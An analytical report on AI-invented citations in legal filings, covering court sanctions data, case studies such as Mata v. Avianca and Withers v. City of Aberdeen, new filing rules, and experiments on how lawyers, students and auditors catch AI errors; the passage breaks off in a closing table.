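This reply works better for citations than for omissions. Suppose a brief takes 20 hours without AI: eight to find authorities, six to read them and six to write. With an AI draft, the lawyer spends seven hours checking 40 citations, at about ten minutes each, and three hours editing, which saves ten hours. A three-hour search for missing authorities reduces the saving to seven hours. Repeating the full eight-hour search reduces it to two, and replacing a few bad citations could take up the rest. These hours are invented, but they illustrate that the paradox depends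 mainly on how much of the research the lawyer has to repeat, which is likely to be little for a routine motion and a lot for a new legal question.

The calculation also assumes that lawyers do the checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that they do, because sanctions make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. That argument holds only for lawyers who expect to be caught. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, though many came from people without a lawyer. When a filer skips the check, the work passes to the judge, the court's clerks and the other side. AI can therefore save the filer time while creating more work overall.

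Williams lists several options for a lawyer when checking takes a lot of work, including using AI only for the parts of a task that are easy to verify. For example, a lawyer can have AI summarise an opinion already open on the screen, but do the search for controlling authority without it.

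## Court sanctions for invented citations, and which check failed

When a lawyer skips these checks and the court notices, the judge often writes a decision about it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected such decisions from around the world since April 2025. His database had 1,522 entries at the end of May 2026. Williams cites a later count of over 2,290, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a total of 2,334 by November 23.

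### What the database counts

An entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material that AI had invented, usually a fake citation. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. Many judges gave only a warning, not a penalty.

People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) of the 1,492 American entries in the database when Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed them on October 12, 2026. Lawyers accounted for 587 (39%). The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and the 2026 count had reached 361 by then. Only 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction.

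These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations courts missed or how many filings people wrote with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American entries with 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or one documented incident per 41,000 cases. But most of those cases may have involved no AI, and Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the real number of incidents is almost certainly higher.

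The share of filings that involve AI is also uncertain. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which a detector flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. Even if the detector was right, complaints mostly set out facts and cite few cases, so they are a poor guide to briefs. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That may be true of the cases courts have caught, but the database cannot show how many they missed.

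The number of new cases seems to be falling, though some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which add up to 1,390. If these figures cover the whole world, as the database's total of 2,334 does, about 944 entries date from before 2026. But the database had only 712 entries at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). So Charlotin probably added more than 200 older decisions during 2026, and the counts for recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

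### Why most of the firms are small

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from the database that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and offices, half were solo practices, 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

Small firms may check less, since a lawyer working alone has no associate to look up the citations and no partner to read the draft. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. Small firms may also use less suitable tools. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified a tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. But six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved those from Lexis, so paying for a legal product did not prevent the problem in those cases. Vaquill's larger count is similar.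 Of the 117 entries that named a tool, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

Small firms may also be more likely than large ones to appear in the database for the same mistake. A large firm that discovers an error can send the judge a letter of apology and a corrected brief, and the judge may never write a decision. But large firms tend to face opponents who can afford to check every citation, which should make the firms' errors easier to catch.

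The 90% figure is less striking than it looks, because Pfefferkorn describes the whole profession as dominated by small and solo practices. Showing that small firms are more likely to file invented citations would require comparing their share of the cases with their share of court filings. A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of briefs from firms of every size.

### Ten cases

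The table shows who caught the errors in ten cases and what happened next.

| Case | Who found the errors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Opposing lawyers | $5,000 penalty |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | The special master, a lawyer appointed to handle disputes over evidence | Two firms paid about $31,100 |
| *Ayinde v. Haringey* (England, 2025) | Opposing lawyers | Barrister and law centre paid £2,000 each; court referred lawyers to their regulators |
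| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Opposing lawyers | Judge reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California, 2025) | The appeals court | $10,000 penalty |
| Orders by two federal judges (New Jersey and Mississippi, 2025) | Lawyers in the cases | Judges withdrew or replaced the orders |
| *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot* (Pennsylvania, 2026) | The judge, who found eight; opposing lawyers flagged one | One lawyer paid $4,000; the other had to share his firm's new AI policy |
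| Sullivan & Cromwell filing (New York, 2026) | Opposing lawyers | Firm apologised to the court |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (Mississippi, 2026) | The judge | Judge removed and fined all four lawyers |
| Delaware federal case (2026) | The court | $3,000 sanctions against two of three lawyers |

In all ten cases, someone outside the office that produced the document found the errors. That is partly because a lawyer who catches a fake citation before filing leaves no public record. Some lawyers do report themselves. Choe-Groves, the judge in an American patent case, recounts that the plaintiff's lawyer told the court that AI had put multiple errors into a brief the two sides had filed jointly.

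Opposing lawyers are not a reliable check on citations. In *Lifetime Well*, a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight authorities that were misquoted, irrelevant or cited for something they did not support. According to the court's order, the judge then waited to see what the opposing lawyers would file. They flagged only one false quotation.

### No check at all

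*Withers* began as a dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi city over legal fees. According to the *Sanctions Order* from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented, six in all. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered this when the court could not locate the cases. Neither side appears to have noticed the other's invented cases.

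On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had drafted the briefs. The plaintiff's lawyer practised alone, had no AI policy, and had been using a drafting program called First Drafts for about six months. She told Aycock she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her.

The city's lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose written policy required lawyers to independently verify the output of its AI research tool, but she did not do so. She said the tool covered the states where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock questioned this, the lawyer said the tool was supposed to cover the wider region.

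Williams uses the Texas firm as an example of a policy that told lawyers to verify without telling them how much verification the tool and task needed. That criticism is fair for many policies, but it explains this failure poorly because the partner checked nothing. Looking up four case names would have been enough to find the problem. The firm relied on the drafter to follow the policy and had nothing in place to stop an unchecked brief from going out.

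Firms with more resources have failed in the same way. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for AI errors in a filing. It said its lawyers had not followed its AI policy and a second review had not caught the errors. In a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the lawyer responsible for false quotations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

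Some lawyers did not check citations even before AI. In *Mezu v. Mezu*, a Maryland appeal, a lawyer who had left the research to a law clerk told the court that he typically did not read the cases he cited, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. That habit was already a breach of duty, but it was less likely to cause trouble when clerks copied citations from a database of real cases.

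Others may not realise that an AI system prepared the material. A senior prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A firm that requires checks only when someone has used an AI tool will miss cases like this, so it is safer to check every citation, whatever its source.

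### Each lawyer relied on another

Several of these briefs had two or more lawyers who could have caught the error. In *Lacey*, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, who wrote the brief from it without knowing that AI had produced the research. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

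The special master, Michael Wilner, found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the cases. If he hadn't looked them up, he might have relied on them in his own order.

Each firm could reasonably assume that the other was competent, but neither asked whether the other had done this particular job. Firms pass human research to each other in the same way, but a lawyer who sends a colleague a list of cases has normally found them somewhere, so the colleague can usually assume the cases exist. That assumption fails with AI research, and the colleague may not know to stop making it.

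In American federal courts, a lawyer from another state often has to work with a local lawyer, who also signs the filings. Both local lawyers in *Withers* signed without reading the citations. One had discussed the substance of the drafts with the plaintiff's lawyer. The other had let the city's lawyer add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and he did not see these two filings before she submitted them. Neither knew their colleague was using AI. Aycock called the case a "prime example" of the risk of acting as a rubber stamp.

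Aycock found that the two drafters had acted in bad faith, fined them $2,500 and $3,500, and barred them from the court's cases for two years. She found the local lawyers careless but not dishonest, and fined them $1,000 each.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules, but only two received $3,000 sanctions. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

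It seems fair to treat a local lawyer who had an hour with a brief differently from the person who wrote it, but the local lawyer is also the last person who can refuse to file it. If a brief's late arrival excuses the local lawyer from reviewing it, out-of-state lawyers have little reason to send drafts earlier. Aycock's approach gives local lawyers a better reason to insist on time to read.

In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. The law centre that had hired her relied on her for the law. When the council's lawyers wrote that they could not find the cases, the law centre treated the errors as cosmetic. The barrister denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either used it without checking or included fake cases deliberately.

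The court heard a second case at the same time, in which a client had used AI to do legal research for his solicitor, the reverse of the usual delegation. The solicitor filed documents based on that research. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had a duty to check the research, but he trusted it as he might have trusted a colleague's.

These failures resemble the pattern described earlier, in which people put less effort into checking when they share the task, but we cannot tell from the court records whether each lawyer would have checked more carefully alone.

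### AI checked AI

*Mata* was the first of these cases to become widely known. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline. He was not admitted to the federal court hearing the claim, so a colleague signed the brief. The colleague read it for style but did not look up the cases it cited.

The airline's lawyers said they could not find several of the decisions. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was real and could be found in legal databases. When the judge demanded copies, the two lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's reply that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

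The question to ChatGPT added no new information because the system had no access to a legal database and was answering from the same source as before. For the same reason, a demand for copies works as a check only if the copies come from somewhere other than the AI system.

In *Noland*, a lawyer wrote the first drafts of an appeal himself, had ChatGPT improve the writing, and ran the results through other AI programs to look for errors. He did not read the final version. Checking with other AI programs did not help, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false.

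In both cases, the lawyers used general chatbots to answer a question that requires a database. Software that searches for each cited case and quotation would probably have caught most of the errors.

### Late edits to a checked draft

*Noland* is also an example of AI adding errors to work that a person had already done. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a reviewer added the errors. Butler Snow, a firm of several hundred lawyers, was defending Alabama's prison system, and one of its lawyers drafted a motion. A partner reviewing it thought one point needed more support, asked ChatGPT for cases, and inserted them without looking them up. The drafter then filed the motion without checking the partner's additions.

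Most review procedures are based on the assumption that a draft gets better as it passes to more senior reviewers, so nobody is responsible for checking what a reviewer adds. A junior lawyer may also hesitate to question a partner's citations. The firm had restricted AI use for research and warned its lawyers about the risk, but those controls did not cover a partner's last-minute edit.

An AI model can introduce errors even when asked only to format references. In a copyright case against Anthropic, the company's lawyers used its AI model, Claude, to format the references in an expert's statement. Claude gave a real article the wrong title and authors, so the reference described an article that did not exist. MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* reports that the judge called the error a "serious concern". The lawyers had checked the citations by hand and missed it.

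A citation check therefore has to cover the version that the lawyer files. If someone changes the text after the check, software can compare the two versions and list every new or changed citation. A person then needs to look up only those.

### Corrections that left errors in place

Some lawyers were told about errors in their filings and then submitted corrections that still contained errors. In *Lacey*, Wilner pointed out two doubtful citations. The lawyers removed them, but the new version still contained at least six other AI errors. In *Leiske*, the filing included invented quotations from real cases. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, according to Brinsa, and the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

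In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up. The lawyers were sanctioned $110,204, the largest amount Vaquill found in an American entry involving a lawyer.

In each case, the lawyers treated the errors as isolated, as auditors have sometimes done with errors in a sample. But two invented cases in a brief are strong evidence that nobody checked the other citations. One of the local lawyers in *Withers* responded better after the judge's order. She checked every citation in all of her side's filings and found more false statements of law, including a fake quotation.

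One of the city's lawyers in *Withers* argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Judge Aycock rejected this argument and adopted the reasoning of the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn*. That judge had called such accuracy a "stroke of pure luck" and said that a lighter sanction for it would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations.

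### Errors in the courts' own orders

Judges delegate work too, and two federal judges issued orders with AI errors in the summer of 2025. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for research without permission. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity to help draft an order. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew or replaced the orders. Both judges later said their staff had released the drafts before the usual review.

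Wingate then introduced a procedure in which a second clerk reviews each draft and staff attach a printed copy of every case it cites. This is more demanding than most law firms' AI policies because an invented case would have no copy to attach. The judge can see that someone found each case and doesn't have to rely on a promise that they did.

An invented case can also pass from a lawyer's brief into a judgment. Charlotin's database lists both a lawyer and a judge as the source of the errors in *H.C. v. Contreras*, a California case. The appeals court reversed the judgment in May 2026. Such errors do more harm in a judgment than in a brief because other lawyers may cite the judgment as law.

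### New filing rules

In March 2026, New York's court system adopted rules on AI, known as Part 161, which took effect on June 1. The rules allow people to use AI and include a model rule that individual judges can adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, review the filing carefully, and independently make sure it contains no invented cases or other invented material. Their signature certifies that they have done this review. The same duties apply to people without a lawyer, whom Williams considers the least able to carry them out.

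Florida amended its rules in 2026 to make filers verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. This is narrower than New York's model rule but easier to test, because a judge can look up whether a case exists but can't tell from a brief how carefully someone reviewed it.

Other courts doubt that they need special rules. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring an AI certificate with every filing and decided against it, according to Vaquill. Clio argues that the existing rules apply to AI just as they apply to a typist or a junior associate. Lawyers in the federal courts already certify their legal arguments under Rule 11, so a second certificate mainly serves as a reminder. That could help someone who does not know about the risk, but it would probably have done little for the partner in *Withers*,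 who had attended courses on AI and ignored her own firm's rule.

A rule requiring filers to attach or link to each case they cite would do more, because they would have to find the case to comply. It would still not show that the case supports the argument, and it could burden people who cannot afford a legal database. Courts could reduce that burden by accepting links to free collections.

### Whether sanctions deter

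Despite the publicity about *Mata*, the number of invented-citation cases involving American lawyers rose every year after it. Lawyers' use of AI was also growing quickly, so nobody can tell whether the average lawyer became more careful without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs they filed.

The recent fall in new cases does not settle the question either. Charlotin attributes it mainly to better AI models and tools, but errors may also have become harder to spot. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit as observing that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

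Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough test of how well the threat of sanctions works. Both groups benefit from better models, but only lawyers can lose their licence, so if the threat works well, lawyers' share of the cases should fall. When Pfefferkorn downloaded the American data in October 2025, it listed 117 cases with lawyers and 160 with self-represented people, so lawyers made up 42% of the combined total. Over the next year, Charlotin added about 470 cases with lawyers and 725 with self-represented people, a share of 39% for lawyers.

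That is a small change for a year in which courts fined, suspended and publicly named many lawyers. It suggests that the sanctions did not have a large deterrent effect, but the evidence is weak because AI use may have grown at different rates in the two groups, and courts may have become more willing to write decisions about lawyers.

A simple calculation suggests why fines alone may not deter much. Suppose that checking a brief takes seven hours and the lawyer values the time at $300 an hour, or $2,100 in total. In Vaquill's data, the median amount that lawyers had to pay was $3,000, counting only entries with a dollar figure. If that were the only cost, a lawyer who cared only about money would save by skipping the check unless the chance of a penalty was above 70%:

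break-even chance = cost of checking / cost of being caught = 2,100 / 3,000 = 70%

The actual chance is surely far lower, since the brief has to contain a bad citation and someone has to notice it. But a sanctioned lawyer may also lose clients, face disciplinary proceedings and appear in search results for years. If all of that costs $100,000, the break-even chance falls to about 2%. So public reprimands and referrals to the bar probably matter more than typical fines.

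The calculation also assumes that lawyers weigh the risk, but some apparently do not, even after a court has caught them. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Withers* filed two more documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case two months after her hearing. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited non-existent cases in the next sentence. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, including one who had four cases in 30 days.

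For such lawyers, an order to change how they work may be more useful than a fine. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent further errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Suspension protects future clients and courts even if it doesn't deter other lawyers.

Courts also tend to reduce penalties for lawyers who admit the problem promptly. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers for six months in June 2026, and wrote that disclosing their AI use and apologising earlier might have earned them a lighter sanction. This leniency discourages cover-ups but does little to make lawyers check before filing.

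Courts could do more to deter invented citations by raising the chance of detection. If they ran every filing through software that looks up each citation, a lawyer who cited an invented case could expect the court to notice within minutes. The court could then return the brief before the other side spent time on it, and even a small fine would be a strong incentive to check. Clerks would have to review false alarms, particularly for unpublished decisions missing from the software's database. The software also wouldn't give lawyers any more reason to check whether a real case supports their argument.

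## Experiments on lawyers and accountants working with AI

Court records show the AI errors that lawyers missed, but not the ones they caught before filing. An experiment can measure both if the researchers know where the errors are.

Studies of people working with AI tend to mix three questions: whether AI helps people produce work, whether it helps them check someone else's work, and whether they catch the AI's mistakes. The answers can differ. A lawyer might write a better memo with AI but leave in a false statement that the AI added. Williams found in July 2026 that existing studies of legal AI did not measure how likely people are to catch the AI's errors.

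### Producing work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, describes the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis. In the trial, GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. The weakest students gained the most.

Newer tools did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons through a problem first. The trial had 127 students at two American law schools, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) in the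 finished work. That doesn't show how well the students checked its output, because a memo without hallucinations could mean that the tool invented nothing or that the student removed what it invented.

In April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published a trial that also tested whether using AI stops students from understanding the law they write about. About 100 students at the University of Minnesota read five sources on an unfamiliar legal topic and wrote a memo summarising the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to check its answers against the sources. The AI group's memos were 50% to 70% better and took less time, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*.

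All the students then wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's problem. The students who had used AI earlier did better, although the researchers had predicted they would do worse. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo, and concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rule. But Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so some may just have had better notes.

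*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested AI agents on working papers for invented audits. The agents helped complete the papers considerably faster than auditors did. The test graded only selected parts of each paper, so it could have missed errors elsewhere. It also did not measure how many errors a supervising auditor would find.

### Revising good work with AI

In the last stage of the Minnesota trial, every student had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Schwarcz suggests that tired students deferred too much to the AI system and did not notice when it made their wording less precise. Writers have trouble spotting such changes because they already know what they meant. Schwarcz calls his explanation speculation, since the trial did not test the cause.

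The result is also less certain than it looks, because no group revised without AI. Any grade is partly luck, so memos with unusually high first grades would tend to score lower if someone graded them again unchanged, and low-scoring memos would tend to score higher. This could account for some of the pattern, and a group revising by hand would have shown how much. Still, the risk is real, as the lawyer in *Noland* found after using ChatGPT to polish an appeal.

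### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

The most informative study of AI-assisted checking is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). Courts grant default judgments when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. The court must still check that the company suing has met the legal requirements, such as proving that it owns the debt. A case has about 55 pages of documents and more than a dozen requirements to verify, and the study estimates that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each one.

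The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and tries to collect them. Three trained law students independently checked each case, taking about 14 minutes each on average, and the majority decided whether the case met each requirement. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases, reduced the amount in 10%, and required the company to correct its papers first in 32%.

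About half of these cases came from a random sample of requests for judgment. Six requests in that sample had defects serious enough to prevent judgment, and the court caught none of them. Six is a small number, but if the court normally caught more than about 39% of such defects, it would miss all six less than 5% of the time.

Worledge and colleagues then built an AI assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant retrieved the relevant pages and extracted quotations and tables. Software discarded any quotation or table it could not find in the original documents. The model then used the remaining evidence to recommend whether to mark the requirement as satisfied, with a short explanation and links to the source pages.

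The trial randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement.

The 6.0% figure understates the improvement, because the students without AI were already right about 88% of the time. With AI, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points to about 94%, so errors fell by nearly half. The published rates imply the following counts for 204 case reviews in each group, with seven requirements per case.

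| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| Total errors | 167 | 91 |

The detection rate rose from 75% to 84%, but about nine-tenths of the reduction in errors came from fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms help a court with little time, because staff have to investigate each one. The results are weaker evidence that the assistant would stop unjust judgments, since the students without AI rejected eight of the 11 cases that should have been refused and those with AI rejected nine. Six of the eight additional defects caught were requests by the company for more than its original complaint allowed.

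The study's time limit may also have affected the results. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. A slow student could therefore be counted as missing a defect they never reached, and the assistant's speed may have helped students find some defects just by letting them finish.

### Catching the assistant's own mistakes

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output when the reviewer would have reached the right answer unaided. Measuring it requires a comparison with people who work without AI, because reviewers would have made some of the same errors anyway. Worledge and colleagues compared how students with and without AI judged the requirements on which the assistant's recommendations were wrong. Students with AI caught most of the mistakes. They followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without AI had judged correctly,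 but only in a few cases per requirement.

The researchers did not plant these mistakes. The published accuracy figures imply that, on the same reviews, the assistant alone made 106 errors and the students using it made 91. The students' review therefore removed a net total of only 15 errors, and the overall difference in performance was not statistically significant.

That small improvement is the net result of many corrections and many new errors. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's 106 mistakes, they accepted at most 52. The other 39 or more of their 91 errors must have come from overruling a correct recommendation. A firm that counts the AI mistakes its reviewers fix, but not the mistakes they add, will overestimate the value of the review.

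The figure for mistakes caught also combines two types of AI error. The assistant could flag a sound requirement, which prompts the reviewer to check it, or pass a defective one, which gives the reviewer a reason not to look further. The overall figure does not show how often reviewers catch the second type, which a court needs to know if it wants to prevent unjust judgments.

### Planted errors and the name on the draft

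Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, planted errors in documents and asked finance and human resources managers to review them. All the managers received the same five drafts of budgets or job descriptions. They had 20 minutes, according to SUCCESS. The researchers told some managers that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee", and the rest that they came from a human employee. The team's preregistered plan, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), names the AI employee ALEX-3.

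Across the whole sample, labelling the draft as the work of an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes, including how many errors managers caught. But 23% of the 1,261 managers surveyed worked at organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. These managers caught 7 percentage points fewer errors when the draft came from an "AI employee". This was a relative fall of 16%, which implies that they caught about 37% of errors with the "AI employee" label and 44% with the "AI tool" label. With the "AI employee" label, they also held themselves less responsible for the work and the AI system more responsible.

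Both rates are below half, like most of those in the experiments on auditors reviewing human work. But the label effect appeared in only one group, which had at most about 290 managers, or fewer than 100 for each label. Firms that put AI on their charts also differ from other firms in many ways, so the chart may not have made managers sensitive to the label. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from BCG, the consulting firm that co-ran the study, reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the effect was limited to one group. A firm with no AI agents on its charts has little reason to expect the same drop.

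Managers in the affected group also asked for additional review more often, by 22 percentage points, or about 44%. That implies an increase from about 50% to 72%. Extra review could make up for the less careful first reading. Suppose a second reviewer catches 44% of the errors left in the documents they receive, and managers pass on documents regardless of how many errors remain in them:

errors left with "AI tool" label = 0.56 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.44) = 44%

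errors left with "AI employee" label = 0.63 × (1 − 0.72 × 0.44) = 43%

The firm would get about the same quality but pay for many more second reviews. If the second reviewer also became less careful and caught only 37%, the "AI employee" drafts would end up slightly worse, with 46% of errors left. The managers probably didn't mean to shift work onto someone else, but a firm that measures only final quality would miss the added cost.

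Every group saw the same drafts, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label. It doesn't show whether errors typical of AI are harder to find than those typical of people. Professionals' accounts suggest that some are. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American public defenders said that misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. They could only describe errors they had noticed, so the interviews may understate the problem.

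### Accountants and auditors

Accountants already review AI output in their daily work. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies, according to CFO Dive. The companies' bookkeeping software used AI to classify transactions and gave each classification a confidence score. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted the classification anyway.

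This suggests that experience helps people use a warning. It doesn't show how many errors either group caught. Counting those would require working out the correct classification for each transaction. A reviewer who concentrates on low scores will miss the errors that the software makes with high confidence. A firm can estimate how common these are by checking a random sample of high-scoring transactions.

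The survey does not represent the whole profession well. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that nearly all the participants used the partner company's software, and the rest worked for the company. Even so, 62% said they were concerned about AI errors, according to Stanford GSB.

People who worry about errors can still miss them. Deloitte had to correct a report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent studies and misquoted a judge. An outside expert in welfare law noticed the errors, according to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*.

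Some professionals make the opposite mistake and reject good AI output. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate legal documents, and the participants preferred those they believed a person had written. One possible cause is a lack of confidence in one's own AI skills. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments in which auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate discounted high-quality advice based on AI. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) reports that experienced auditors, in what appears to be the same research, ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills.

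To test whether people rely on AI appropriately, researchers have to show them both correct and wrong output, because a study with only correct output favours trusting reviewers and one with only wrong output favours suspicious reviewers. They also have to report both how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch wrong output. The direction of the errors may matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with deliberately wrong scores, some too harsh and some too lenient. A similar test for auditors could include both overstated and understated amounts.

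### Why cited evidence may help more than an explanation

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations increased over-reliance. They also cite studies in which people relied less on wrong answers when explanations helped them check the evidence.

Suppose an AI assistant says that a lawsuit is on time because the borrower last paid in December 2022 and the limit is four years. The explanation would sound just as reasonable if the true date were December 2018. A link to the payment record lets the reviewer check the date in seconds.

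Citations should therefore help most when an answer is slow to find but quick to confirm. The Los Angeles results fit this. Errors fell by 47% for the last payment date, 48% for the debtor's address and 62% for the balance owed, and reviewers judged each of these at least 30% faster. All three require searching pages of evidence for a particular fact. Proving who owned the debt takes more reasoning because the reviewer has to connect several sales, and the improvements on that question were not statistically significant.

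However, the trial does not prove that the citations caused the improvement, because students had either the whole assistant, with its recommendations, explanations and citations, or no assistant. Isolating the effect of the citations would have required another group that saw the same recommendations without them.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of AI help for 206 law students answering questions about three legal complaints. Some students got a one-sentence AI summary, some got AI highlighting in the complaint, some got both, and some got neither. Highlighting cut the average time from about 22 minutes to 16, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The summary made no difference, and students who had both were slower than those with highlighting alone.

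One plausible reason is that highlighting keeps people reading the source, while a single sentence leaves out details needed to answer the questions. But in a related study, the same team found that highlighting did not change how students divided their time between parts of the document, so it is unclear how highlighting saved time.

The experiment also provides little evidence about catching AI errors, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both judged ready to publish (58 of the 100 they considered). They collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, using a specialised model from Thomson Reuters, where two of the researchers worked.

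An accurate citation can support a wrong conclusion. If a file contains two different payment dates and the assistant quotes only one, a reviewer who checks the link will find the quotation but not the date the assistant left out. Checking the citations in a brief doesn't reveal omissions either.

### From students to professionals

Four of the six studies in the table tested law students. The last row describes field data, so it has no group randomly assigned to work without AI.

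| Study | Participants | Task | Planted errors? | Errors caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students | Check debt cases | No | 75% of case defects without AI, 84% with it; most AI mistakes | 26% less per requirement |
| Bednar and colleagues | About 100 law students | Write and revise memos | No | Not measured | Less for the first memo |
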